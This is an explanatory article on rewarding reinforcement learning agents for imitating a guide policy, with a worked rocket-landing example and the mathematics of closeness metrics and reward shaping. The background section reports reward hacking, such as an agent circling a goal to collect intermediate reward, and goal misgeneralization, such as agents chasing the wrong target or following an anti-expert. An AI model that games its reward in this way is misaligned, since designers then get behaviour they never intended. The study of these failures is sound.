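# Rewarding a reinforcement learning agent for imitating a guide policy, and how this can change its goal

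## Background: rewards, guides and three meanings of "goal"

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent, usually a neural network, learns by trial and error to choose the actions that bring it the most reward. A designer writes a formula that assigns a number, the reward, to each step of the agent's behaviour. Trial and error can take very long on hard tasks, so designers often shorten it using an existing controller, such as a hand-built autopilot or a network from an earlier project. One way is to give the agent extra reward whenever it acts as that controller would. This can speed up training considerably, but it also changes the quantity that training maximises, so the best behaviour under the new reward may differ from the best behaviour for the original task. Whether it does depends largely on how good the existing controller is and how heavily the extra reward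 is weighted.

### A rocket landing as a reinforcement learning problem

This section explains the basic terms using one task, landing a simulated rocket, from *Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2024). The simulation uses a detailed model from the Chinese launch company LandSpace. Each attempt, or *episode*, begins about 2,000 metres up, with the rocket falling at roughly 300 metres per second and up to about 500 metres to the side of the pad. A landing succeeds if the rocket touches down within 5 metres of the target along each horizontal axis, nearly upright, with a vertical speed of at most 1 metre per second. The episode fails if the rocket reaches the ground in any other condition, runs out of fuel or starts to climb again.

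The *state* is everything about the rocket and its surroundings that affects what happens next, including position, velocity, tilt, fuel and wind. At each step the agent picks an *action*, which in this task is four numbers between −1 and 1. Three steer the rocket and one sets the thrust. The simulator then computes the next state. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. In this task, the policy works from an observation of thirteen measurements that leaves out part of the state, including the wind, which can blow at up to 15 metres per second from any direction.

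In its plainest form the reward is 1 when the rocket reaches an acceptable landing and 0 at every other step. This is the *task reward*, the reward as the designer specifies it for the task before adding anything. The *return* of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards,

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Jiang and colleagues use γ = 0.995. A landing at step 100 is then worth 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 0.61, a landing at step 200 about 0.37, and a crash nothing at all.

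Returns vary from one episode to the next because the wind varies. The *value function* of a policy averages over this variation. V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards if the agent follows the policy. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and follows the policy after that. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher value in any state. A policy that is optimal for one reward may be poor for another.

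### Why a reward only at success is hard to learn from

Training normally starts from a policy that acts more or less at random. The learning algorithm makes actions more likely if they preceded high returns, which works only if some returns are higher than others. A random policy almost never lands a rocket, so almost every episode returns 0 and the algorithm has little basis for favoring some actions over others. Jiang and colleagues say that exploration is then driven by "luck" alone.

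Simple exploration methods act at random until they come across a reward, so the amount of experience they need can grow exponentially with the length of the task. Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2022) illustrate this with a combination lock in *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose a lock has two buttons and takes 20 presses to open, and one wrong press ends the attempt. Random pressing opens it about once in a million attempts, or about once in a trillion if it takes 40 presses. Methods that keep track of their own uncertainty avoid this growth in theory, but Uchendu and colleagues point out that uncertainty is hard to quantify when a neural network works from camera images.

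An obvious remedy is to reward progress along the way, which is called *reward shaping*. Designing such a reward can take a lot of work. Jiang and colleagues cite OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, whose designers balanced more than twenty reward components. Chowdhury and Joshi (2026), in *Curriculum-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Far-Range Rocket Landing*, count fifteen hand-tuned constants in an earlier reward for landing a rocket, and their own replacement still has more than a dozen weights.

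Rewarding an agent for intermediate steps can also go wrong in a well-known way. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) recounts how an agent rewarded for hitting intermediate targets on the way to a goal learned to circle the goal at varying distances, collecting reward indefinitely and never finishing. Jiang and colleagues therefore adopted two rules. The first is that every step before the end of the flight earns zero, because agents can exploit intermediate rewards in unexpected ways. The second is that the final reward is never negative, because discounting shrinks later penalties and so would encourage the agent to delay the end. Their only concession was partial credit at touchdown for near misses. An imitation bonus deliberately breaks the first rule, since an agent can earn it at every step of the flight.

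### Guides and where they come from

Engineers usually have an existing method to start from. The LandSpace simulator, for example, came with a baseline controller that combines several reference trajectories with PID control. PID control is a standard technique that corrects an error based on its current size, its accumulated past and its rate of change. The baseline controller keeps the rocket stable and manages the descent in normal conditions, but it adapts badly to disturbances and lands successfully only 8% of the time.

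That figure comes from one simulator and uses one strict definition of success. Chowdhury and Joshi (2026), in *Curriculum-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Autonomous Rocket Landing under Atmospheric Uncertainty*, warn against comparing success rates between landing studies that differ in starting conditions, touchdown criteria and tests. A controller that fails in 92% of cases is weak, but it is still better than random thrust. It brings the rocket down in roughly the right orientation to roughly the right place, which a random policy would take a very long time to learn to do. Jiang and colleagues concluded that the learning algorithm should use the controller strategically and not just imitate it, and the agent they trained with its help landed 97% of the time.

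Training a policy purely to imitate is called *behaviour cloning*. An engineer records what a demonstrator observed and did, then trains a policy by supervised learning to give the same action for the same observation. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey, describes this as ordinary regression of actions on observations. A clone's small errors tend to lead it into situations that the recordings do not cover. A refinement called DAgger (dataset aggregation) addresses this by letting the partly trained policy act and asking the expert what it should have done in the states it reached. Neither version uses the task reward, so nothing in the training pushes the clone to do better than its demonstrator. The rocket's baseline controller lands 8% of the time, and an exact clone of it would do the same.

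A *guide policy*, or guide, is an existing controller. The *learner*, the agent in reinforcement learning, earns reward for matching the guide's actions. One possible guide is a classical controller, such as a PID system, which engineers write by hand and understand well.

Planners are another source of guides. A planner uses a model of the vehicle to compute a good trajectory, and Chowdhury and Joshi name the first stage of the Falcon 9 rocket as an operational system that relies on such optimisation in real time. Planning takes a lot of computation, and the results are only as good as the model. A planner too slow to fly a vehicle may still serve as a guide in training, because a simulator can be paused while the planner runs. The planner's output can also be used to train a faster policy. *GCImOpt* (2026) trains networks to imitate optimal trajectories in this way and measures how far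 they fall short of the optimum, as they normally do to some degree.

A guide can also be a trained network. Jiang and colleagues used the agent from their first round of training as the guide for a second, in which they also required smooth engine commands. Finally, a guide can be a policy trained to copy a human or other demonstrator. In *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy learned from demonstrations predicts a path for a robot's end-effector (its gripper or tool), and the learner earns reward for following that path.

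Researchers also use the word "guide" more broadly than this. In the methods of Uchendu and colleagues and of Jiang and colleagues, the guide controls the first steps of an episode, and the learner then takes over from the state the guide has reached. The guide controls fewer steps as training goes on. The reward is unchanged, so the learner gains nothing by resembling the guide. The analysis by Uchendu and colleagues assumes only that the guide visits the states a good policy would visit, so the guide can choose wrong actions in those states. A reward for imitation instead depends on how closely the learner matches the guide's actions, including the wrong ones.

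With such a reward, training maximises the *shaped reward*,

shaped reward = task reward + λ × imitation term.

The *imitation term* increases as the learner's action gets closer to the guide's, and a larger *weight* λ makes this term count more. At λ = 0, the learner is rewarded only for the task.

### Three meanings of "goal"

Whether an imitation term changes the agent's goal depends on what "goal" means. The word can refer to what the designer wants, what the shaped reward makes optimal, or what the trained agent is disposed to pursue. According to Analytics India Magazine, DeepMind researchers drew a similar distinction among an ideal specification (the "wishes"), a design specification (the "blueprint") and a revealed specification (the "behaviour").

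**What the designer wants.** *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) represents the designer's preferences by one reward function and has the agent optimise another, a proxy, because real preferences are hard to write down in full. Even the simple reward for landing is a proxy in this sense. Jiang and colleagues wanted engine commands that real actuators could follow, but a reward of 1 for touching down correctly does not depend on how violently the commands fluctuate on the way. They had to build smoothness into the training separately. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of such cases, concludes that agents often satisfy the task as defined but not as intended. This is usually called *reward hacking*. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) reports a formal criterion under which a proxy is hackable if one policy scores strictly higher than another on the proxy but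 strictly lower on the true reward.

**What the shaped reward makes optimal.** This is a mathematical fact about a reward and an environment, and it holds whether or not anyone trains an agent. The optimal policy can depend on λ, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that the imitation term is 1 on every step where the learner's action equals the guide's and 0 otherwise, that λ is 0.01, and that γ is 0.995 as before. One policy copies the guide for 200 steps and crashes, earning about 1.27 in discounted imitation reward. Another agrees with the guide on every second step and lands at step 200, earning about 0.63 for imitation and 0.37 for the landing, or 1.00 in total. If these were the only policies available, copying the guide and crashing would be optimal. At λ = 0.001 the totals are about 0.13 and 0.43, so landing is optimal, although neither the task reward nor what the designer wants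 has changed.

**What the trained agent is disposed to pursue.** Training produces a network that at most approximates an optimal policy for the shaped reward, and only in the situations it met during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) distinguishes the "intended objective", the reward used in training, from the "behavioral objective", the reward the agent appears to optimise when conditions change. In its best-known example, an agent played a video game in which only a coin gave reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored the coin and ran competently to the end. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the same example to argue that an agent can learn the wrong goal even if the designer specifies the right one perfectly.

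An agent can score highly in training without pursuing reward itself, because there completing the task and receiving reward usually go together. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. Whether common training methods tend to produce such agents is in dispute.

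Proofs about imitation terms therefore concern the second meaning of "goal". They show which policies are optimal under a shaped reward, but not what a particular network has learned. Claims about the third meaning need separate evidence, chiefly from how the agent behaves when following the guide would not accomplish the task. An agent's goals in these two senses can differ even when λ is zero. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at first. It was never rewarded for imitation, but it learned to do the task by following an expert that knew the order. When the expert was replaced with an "anti-expert", the agent followed that too, despite receiving negative rewards.

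## How the imitation term is built and how closeness is measured

The shaped reward for taking action a in state s is r(s, a) + λ·c(s, a), where r is the task reward, c is the imitation term, and λ is the imitation term's weight. To compute c, a program looks up the guide's choice in each state the learner reaches and scores the learner's action against it. The formula for c is the *closeness metric*. It determines how much each departure from the guide lowers the reward. It also determines how strong a given λ is, since a weight of 0.1 can barely affect the learner under one metric and almost force it to copy the guide under another. Papers often write the weight as α or β, and a few apply it to the task reward instead of the imitation term, so readers need to convert published weights before comparing them.

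### Distance between two actions

The simplest metric takes a single action a_g from the guide and scores the learner by the negative squared distance to it:

c(s, a) = −‖a − a_g‖².

The squared distance is the sum of the squared differences between the components of the two actions. A learner that agrees with the LandSpace rocket's baseline controller on all three steering commands and differs by 0.3 in thrust scores −0.09. Doubling the difference quadruples the penalty, so small corrections to the guide's action add very little penalty. The metric works with any guide that outputs an action, including a PID controller, which outputs no probabilities.

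Summing squared differences makes sense only if the components are comparable. Suppose a robot's action combines a force in newtons with a wrist angle in radians. A force error of 10 newtons adds 100 to the penalty, while a wrist error of 0.1 radians, almost six degrees, adds 0.01. The learner would copy the forces and could mostly ignore the wrist. Rescaling every component to a common range, such as the rocket's −1 to 1, keeps the choice of units from affecting the penalty. But some components may still matter more to the task than others, which is one reason some roboticists compare positions of the robot's hand instead.

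Squared error also grows without limit if the actions do, so one wild disagreement can swamp the task reward. A bounded alternative is

c(s, a) = exp(−k‖a − a_g‖²),

which equals 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the actions move apart. The constant k sets the tolerance. With k = 10, an error of 0.3 scores 0.41 and an error of 1 scores 0.00005. A learner that is already far from the guide loses almost nothing by moving further away, but it also gains almost nothing by moving slightly closer. The curve is steepest at an error of 1/√(2k), about 0.22 in this case, and well beyond that it gives training hardly any direction.

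Dey, Pendurkar and colleagues (2022), in *A Joint Imitation-Reinforcement Learning Framework for Reduced Baseline Regret*, use a curve of this kind to improve on an existing controller without performing much worse than it during training. They subtract |r|·(1 − exp(−‖a − a_g‖/σ²)) from the task reward r. The distance is not squared, a smaller σ² requires more precise imitation, and the penalty never exceeds the size of the task reward. The penalty applies only at steps where the existing controller chose the action. For each of these steps, the program adds an invented record in which the learner took its own action, reached the same next state and received the reduced reward.

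Earlier work applied a fixed penalty whenever the agent's action differed from the guide's. This can work when there are only a few discrete actions. Continuous actions almost never match exactly, so the agent would receive the same penalty for a near miss as for a large error, and Dey and colleagues point out that it might then never converge on the guide's policy.

Squared error and the exponential also differ in sign. Squared error is at best zero, whereas the exponential is positive at every step. In the earlier example, the learner that copied its guide for 200 steps and then crashed would collect about 127λ from the exponential and nothing from squared error. If the learner's behaviour affects when an episode ends, the exponential favours longer episodes, and squared error favours shorter ones unless the match is perfect. Subtracting 1 from the exponential turns it into a penalty without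 changing its shape.

### The guide's likelihood

Many guides are trained networks that output a probability for every action. The imitation term can then be the logarithm of the probability that the guide gives to the learner's action:

c(s, a) = log π_g(a|s).

The imitation term can be the log-likelihood of the learner's action under the guide, meaning the log of the probability that the guide gives to that action. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues, 2019) lists this as "entropy regularised" distillation, one of the ways to transfer behaviour from one policy to another. The log-likelihood can be the whole reward, so that the learner only imitates, or the designer can add the task reward to it. Its sum over an episode is the log-probability that the guide would have made all the same choices in the states the learner passed through. The imitation term is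 −0.69 for an action to which the guide gives probability 0.5, −4.6 for one with probability 0.01, and negative infinity for one the guide never takes.

For continuous actions, the guide's output is usually a Gaussian, a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. For a single component,

log π_g(a|s) = −(a − μ)²/(2σ²) − ln(σ√(2π)).

The log-probability of an action under a Gaussian guide is the negative squared error divided by 2σ², plus a term that does not depend on the action. *Score-Based Diffusion Policy Compatible with Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Transport* (Sun, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses the same link in behaviour cloning, where maximising the likelihood of demonstrations under a Gaussian of equal width in every direction reduces to minimising squared error. An engineer who penalises squared distance from a PID controller is therefore implicitly treating the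 controller as a Gaussian guide of fixed width.

The width σ strongly affects the penalty. An error of 0.3 gives a penalty of 0.09/0.02 = 4.5 at σ = 0.1, and 0.09/0.0002 = 450 at σ = 0.01. If σ is the same in every state, a smaller λ can compensate for a smaller σ, because only the ratio λ/(2σ²) affects the learner's choices. But a cloned network often outputs a different σ in each state, so the effective weight on imitation varies even though λ is constant. The guide can also be wrong where σ is small. Rudner, Lu and colleagues found in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) that σ collapsed in states the demonstrations did not cover, which can destabilise training.

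When σ varies, the part of the formula that does not depend on the action also changes. A perfect match scores about +1.4 at σ = 0.1 and +3.7 at σ = 0.01 (a probability density can exceed 1, so its logarithm can be positive). A learner can therefore raise its score by moving to states where the guide's output is narrow, without imitating the guide any better.

Likelihood handles units better than plain squared error. If the guide has a separate σ for each component, the likelihood formula divides each error by that σ. Changing a component from metres to centimetres multiplies both the error and σ by 100, so the ratio stays the same. But σ reflects how much the guide varies, not how much the component matters, so a guide that is very consistent about something harmless will make the learner consistent about it too.

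Log-likelihood rewards the learner most for always taking the guide's most likely action, rather than for matching the guide's probabilities, as Czarnecki and colleagues prove. When the learner samples actions from its policy π, its average score in a state is Σ π(a|s) log π_g(a|s), which is the negative of the *cross-entropy* of the learner's policy relative to the guide's. This score is a weighted average of the guide's log-probabilities, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Suppose a guide takes three routes with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. An exact copy scores −1.09 on average, and a learner that always takes the most common route scores −0.92.

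*TGRL* (Shenfeld, Hong and colleagues, 2023) subtracts this cross-entropy from the task reward at every step and describes the result as a form of reward shaping. It clips the cross-entropy, which would otherwise become infinite if the learner took an action to which the guide gives zero probability.

Cross-entropy is not symmetric, so swapping the two policies changes which learner policy minimises it. *Guide-weighted* cross-entropy, −Σ π_g(a|s) log π(a|s), averages over the guide's actions instead of the learner's, and is smallest when the learner's probabilities equal the guide's.

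### KL divergence and its exact solution

The KL divergence from the learner's policy to the guide's is

KL(π‖π_g) = Σ π(a|s) ln[π(a|s)/π_g(a|s)].

The KL penalty equals the cross-entropy averaged over the learner's actions, minus the learner's *entropy*, −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s), which measures how random the learner is. It is therefore a log-likelihood reward with a bonus for randomness, and the bonus exactly offsets the pull towards the most common action. In the example of the three routes, an exact copy now receives no penalty, and a learner that always takes the most common route receives a penalty of 0.92. Because the penalty for a perfect match is zero in every state, the learner no longer gains by seeking out states in which the guide is confident.

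Rudner and colleagues write the return that training maximises as the discounted sum of r − λ·KL(π‖π_g). Each term depends on all the learner's action probabilities in a state, not only on the action it takes. The term is not strictly an ordinary reward function, because the same action in the same state can give a different value as the learner's policy changes. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy generally randomises, whereas an ordinary reward in a fully observed environment with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy that doesn't.

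If both policies are Gaussian, the KL divergence contains the squared difference of their means divided by twice the guide's variance. For two Gaussians of equal width whose means differ by 0.3, the divergence is 4.5 at σ = 0.1 and 450 at σ = 0.01. The divergence also depends on the learner's width. A learner with the same mean as the guide but σ = 0.1 is still penalized by about 47 per step if the guide has σ = 0.01, because the learner explores more widely.

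The best policy under a KL penalty has an exact formula. In a given state, the learner has to choose probabilities that maximise

Σ π(a|s)Q(s, a) − λ Σ π(a|s) ln[π(a|s)/π_g(a|s)]

and add up to 1. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another must gain nothing, so the derivative Q(s, a) − λ ln[π(a|s)/π_g(a|s)] − λ has to be the same for every action. Rearranging gives

π(a|s) ∝ π_g(a|s)·exp(Q(s, a)/λ),

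where the symbol ∝ means "proportional to": dividing by the total over all actions makes the probabilities add up to 1. When the penalty is part of the return, Q includes the KL penalties the learner will pay in later states.

Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, call this solution well known and use it without training a learner. They clone a guide, train a separate network to estimate Q, and shift each of the guide's actions towards higher Q as it is generated. In the formula, the learner reweights the guide's probabilities, so an action to which the guide gives probability zero stays at zero, however valuable it is.

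A one-step choice shows how the metrics differ. Suppose the guide gives probability 0.9 to an action worth 0 and probability 0.1 to an action worth 1. If the imitation term is λ times the guide's log-likelihood, the worse action scores λ ln 0.9 and the better one scores 1 + λ ln 0.1. The better action scores higher if λ(ln 0.9 − ln 0.1) = λ ln 9 is less than 1, so the learner always takes it when λ is below 1/ln 9, or about 0.455, and always takes the worse action when λ is above that.

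With KL, the worse action has a relative weight of 0.9 and the better action has a relative weight of 0.1·exp(1/λ). At λ = 1, the better action's weight is about 0.27, so its probability is 0.27/1.17, or 0.23. At λ = 0.25, its weight is about 5.46 and its probability is 0.86. The probability is one half at λ = 1/ln 9 and changes gradually around that value, whereas with log-likelihood it switches all at once there. The table gives the probability of the better action under the best policy for each metric. The last column comes from maximising the expected task reward minus λ times the guide-weighted cross-entropy.

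| λ | Log-likelihood | KL divergence | Guide-weighted cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 1 | above 0.999 | 0.91 |

At λ = 0.1, the KL learner almost never takes the guide's most common action, while the learner with guide-weighted cross-entropy still takes it about one time in eleven. Guide-weighted cross-entropy goes to infinity as the learner's probability for any action the guide uses goes to zero, so as long as λ is above zero, this learner must still sometimes take the guide's bad actions.

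### Guides with two good actions

Suppose a vehicle is heading for an obstacle and the guide steers left (−0.5) half the time and right (+0.5) half the time. If the program samples one action from the guide at each step and uses squared error as the penalty, a learner that always steers left, or always steers right, gets a penalty of 0 or 1 with equal chance, which averages 0.5. A learner that drives straight ahead gets a penalty of 0.25 every time, so the action with the lowest average penalty is the one that hits the obstacle.

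The bounded metric does better here, giving picking a side about 0.50 on average and driving straight 0.08 when k = 10. Log-likelihood separates the two choices more sharply. If the guide's distribution is a mixture of two Gaussians with σ = 0.1, picking a side scores about 0.7 and driving straight about −11.

The result of minimizing KL divergence depends on which policy the average is taken over, at least when the learner is too simple to represent all of the guide's options. Czarnecki and colleagues illustrate this by fitting a single Gaussian to a mixture of four. Minimizing KL(π‖π_g) places the Gaussian on one of the guide's options, while minimizing KL(π_g‖π) places it between them. A learner that could match the guide exactly would arrive at the same policy either way.

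If the guide is a deterministic controller that always steers left, no averaging takes place, but squared error still gives swerving right the full penalty of 1, even though it is just as safe. No metric can give credit for an alternative that is absent from the guide's output.

Likelihoods are also not always available. Recent robot policies often use *flow matching* or *diffusion*, in which a network turns random noise into an action over many small steps. These networks can represent several distinct good actions, but Zhou and colleagues note that their likelihoods cannot be evaluated exactly. *GoldenStart* (Zhang, Sun and Xiong, 2026) trains a faster network to match such a guide and returns to squared error. It avoids the averaging problem by giving both networks the same noise. For each draw of noise, the learner has to match only the guide's action for that draw, so some draws can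 lead left and others right.

Outside such cases, the choice of metric may not matter much. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, see no fundamental argument for preferring one distance to another. Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared KL with two other measures on simulated walking and running robots. These were maximum mean discrepancy, which compares samples from the two policies, and Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one policy into the other. None of the three had a consistent advantage. But the guide in those tests was a single partly trained policy with noise added, so the tests probably included few states with two separate good actions.

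### In the reward or in the training loss

It also matters where the imitation term enters training. Many learning algorithms train two networks together. A *critic* estimates the action value Q, and an *actor*, which is the policy, learns to choose actions with high estimated Q. A designer can add the imitation term to the reward, so that the critic learns to predict it along with the task reward, or only to the actor's *training loss*, the quantity that each update of the policy reduces.

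Wu and colleagues call these options "value penalty" and "policy regularization". Let D(s) stand for the distance between the two policies in state s. With a value penalty, the critic learns to predict

r + γ[Q(s′, a′) − λD(s′)],

where s′ is the next state and a′ the learner's action there, and the actor maximises Q(s, a) − λD(s). The value of an action thus includes every imitation penalty that will follow from it. With policy regularization, the actor maximises the same expression, but λ is zero in the critic's target. The learner then weighs closeness in the current state against future task reward and ignores future closeness.

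For example, a learner stands at a fork where both turns get the same imitation score. On the left road, the guide's action is the best one and earns 1. On the right road, the guide's action earns 0, and another action, at a squared distance of 1 from it, earns 1.2. With λ = 0.5 and no discounting, a learner already on the right road takes the action that earns 1.2 whether the imitation term is in its reward or its loss, because 1.2 − 0.5 is more than 0. At the fork, a learner with the term in its reward values the left road at 1 and the right road at 0.7, so it turns left. With the term in its loss, it would value the right road at 1.2 and turn right. The imitation reward therefore leads the learner to avoid a road where it would depart from the guide's action, and it earns 0.2 less task reward as a result.

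An imitation term in the loss can still affect earlier choices, but only by changing how much task reward the agent earns later. At λ = 1.5, both learners would follow the guide on the right road and earn nothing there, so both would turn left.

TD3+BC, a method by Fujimoto and Gu, puts the imitation term in the loss. It learns only from recorded data, and its guide is whatever policy produced that data. The actor maximises Q(s, π(s)) − λ(π(s) − a)², where π(s) is the learner's action and a is the recorded one. The original formula multiplies Q by the weight instead, so its weight is the reciprocal of λ here. Adding the term to an existing algorithm took one line of code.

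In *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues add a guide-weighted cross-entropy term to the loss and shrink its weight, λ, during training. They state that the learner is not meant to converge to its guide. On thirty tasks in simulated 3D environments, λ was almost negligible after 2 billion of 10 billion steps, and the learner finally outperformed the guide by 43%. The learner was also a much larger network, so the gain is not due to the method alone.

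The two placements can be combined. In *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) note that most earlier methods penalised only the actor or only the critic. They apply squared error to both with separate weights, so that present and future closeness can count by different amounts. Their method averaged 76.8 on a set of maze tasks, compared with 28.7 for TD3+BC. It also used deeper networks and a different discount factor, among other changes, so this comparison alone does not show how much the separate weights contributed.

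A term in the reward gives training a definite objective, the expected return under the shaped reward. A term in the loss may not. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that when the learner generates its own experience, as in kickstarting, the usual updates for the imitation loss are in general not the gradient of any function. Changing the policy affects both how well the learner matches the guide in the states it visits and which states it visits. The updates take account only of the matching. (TD3+BC draws its states from fixed recordings, so changing the policy does not change which states it trains on.)

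If there is no task reward and the policy is a table with a separate entry for each state, the updates still converge to the guide. Adding a task reward can make them cycle instead. Czarnecki and colleagues construct a game in which the learner turns left or right twice. After a first turn to the right, the task reward favours left, but the imitation loss favours right more strongly. After a first turn to the left, the task reward favours left and the imitation loss has no effect. The learner cannot tell the two situations apart, so it must use the same probability of turning left in both.

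When the learner mostly goes left at the second turn, the task reward favors turning right at the first. Once it mostly turns right first, the imitation loss pushes its second turn right as well, which makes that route worse. The learner then drifts back to turning left first, where the task reward pushes its second turn left again, and the cycle repeats forever. Researchers usually make training settle by lowering the learning rate or stopping early, which can hide the problem.

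Giving the learner a reward equal to the negative of the imitation loss in the next state stops the updates from cycling when the task reward is added. With this reward, the updates follow the gradient of an actual objective, the total imitation loss over the learner's own episodes.

The same decomposition helps with log-likelihood, which is a noisy signal when it comes only through the reward. In tests on 1,000 random grid worlds, learning from this reward signal slowed drastically as the number of actions rose from four to about 4,000. Czarnecki and colleagues put the current step's cross-entropy in the loss, where the program can average exactly over all actions, and left later steps in the reward. This removed the slowdown without changing the objective.

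## What can be proved: when the imitation term changes the optimal policy

Adding a term to the reward does not always change which policies are optimal. For instance, an imitation term equal to the task reward would only scale it up, leaving the same policies optimal. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identifies which additions leave the optimal policies unchanged in every task. Most imitation terms are not among them, so their effect depends on the task, the guide and λ. For one common type of imitation term, a short derivation gives an upper bound on how much task return the learner can lose.

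### Additions that never change the optimum

In potential-based shaping, the designer assigns a number Φ(s), the *potential*, to every state. An agent that moves from state s to state s′ then receives the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Roughly speaking, moving to a state of higher potential earns reward and moving back loses it again. Over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted extra rewards add up to

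[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

In this telescoping sum, every potential between the first and the last appears twice, with opposite signs, and cancels. The total is −Φ(s₀) if the episode ends in a terminal state with potential zero, or if it never ends and the potential is bounded, because γᵀ then shrinks the last term to zero. The agent does not choose its starting state, so every policy gets the same total.

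If γ = 0.95 and a three-step episode passes through states with potentials 0, 0.5 and 0.8 before ending in a terminal state with potential 0, the extra rewards are 0.475, 0.26 and −0.8. After discounting, they are 0.475, 0.247 and −0.722. The final negative reward cancels the two positive ones, so the total is 0, which is the negative of the starting potential.

Shaping of this kind changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best and the gap between any two policies stays the same. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the theorem, points out that potential-based shaping therefore also preserves near-optimal policies. This matters in practice because training rarely reaches an exact optimum. A badly chosen potential can still slow learning and waste exploration, according to course slides from Brown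 University (2024).

The potential has to be zero in every terminal state, including those that count as failure. Suppose that Φ measures how close the rocket is to the pad, and that a wreck next to the pad keeps a potential of 0.5. With γ = 0.995, a crash there at step 200 adds 0.995²⁰⁰ × 0.5, or about 0.18, to the agent's return, which a crash further away would not. The classical theorem assumes a potential that does not change over time, but many current systems revise their extra rewards during training, as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. A potential that changes over time can be safe too. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) recover an earlier result of Devlin and Kudenko, in which the extra reward is γΦ(s′, t + 1) − Φ(s, t), so that each state's potential is evaluated at the time the agent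 is there. The sum still telescopes, so every policy's return changes by the same amount.

### The converse, and what it leaves open

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. For any added reward that no choice of Φ can produce, there is at least one task, meaning some combination of transition probabilities and task reward, in which the addition changes the optimal policies. This does not imply that the addition changes the optimum in every task, or in the one an engineer is working on. Ng and colleagues say only that such additions "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made" about the task.

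The 1999 proof assumes that nothing is known about how the environment behaves, so the task in which an added reward changes the optimal policy could involve a jump from any state to any other. In practice, engineers know that some transitions are impossible. Jenner and colleagues show that this partial knowledge often doesn't help, because potential-based shaping is still the only addition that is safe in all the remaining tasks. Their proof requires that wherever a state could lead to two different next states, the environment might be one in which the agent's action determines which one follows. This condition holds for an engineer who knows that the task is a grid world, but not where the walls are or how reliably the agent moves.

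For one fixed and fully known task, the range of safe additions is wider. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give the exact condition. A new reward R′ has the same optimal policies as the old one if and only if some function Ψ of the state satisfies

E[R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality for exactly those actions that were optimal before. E stands for the average over the possible next states. Ψ is the value function of the new optimum, so the condition requires that every action that used to be best is still best and that every other action is still worse.

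A fixed bonus for matching the guide does not change the optimal policy if the task never ends, each state has a single best action, and the guide always takes it. The policy that earns the most task reward then also earns the bonus at every step. If a state instead has two equally good actions and the guide takes only one of them, the bonus breaks the tie in favor of the guide's action. This removes some policies from the optimal set, but those that remain still earn the maximum task return.

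Passing the test gives weaker protection than using a potential. The test depends on the transition probabilities, so an imitation term that is safe in a simulator can be unsafe on the real vehicle, where the same action has slightly different results. The test also protects only the optimal policies, not the order of the others. Skalse and colleagues note that practical algorithms are not guaranteed to find a global optimum, so it may be prudent to preserve the order of all policies.

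### Why a bonus for the guide's action is not a potential

The expression γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) depends on the two states but not on the action, whereas an imitation term is meant to distinguish one action from another. Jenner and colleagues prove that any addition that is safe in all tasks must give the same amount to every action leading from s to s′.

For the idea of the proof, suppose that a robot can open a door with either hand and ends up in the same state both ways. The guide uses the left hand, and the learner earns a bonus of 0.1 for doing the same. If using the right hand saves energy worth 0.05 in task reward, it is the better choice for the task, but the left hand earns 0.05 more shaped reward because of the bonus. The same construction works for a bonus of any size, since we can always choose a task reward that is higher for the other action by half the bonus.

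In some tasks, no two actions from the same state lead to the same next state, so the bonus could in principle be written as a function of the current and next states. For these tasks, a second test is to add up the bonus over a loop that returns the agent to its starting state. Potential-based shaping without discounting adds up to exactly zero over any such loop. A bonus for matching the guide is never negative, so the agent gains reward on every lap of a loop that contains even one matching step.

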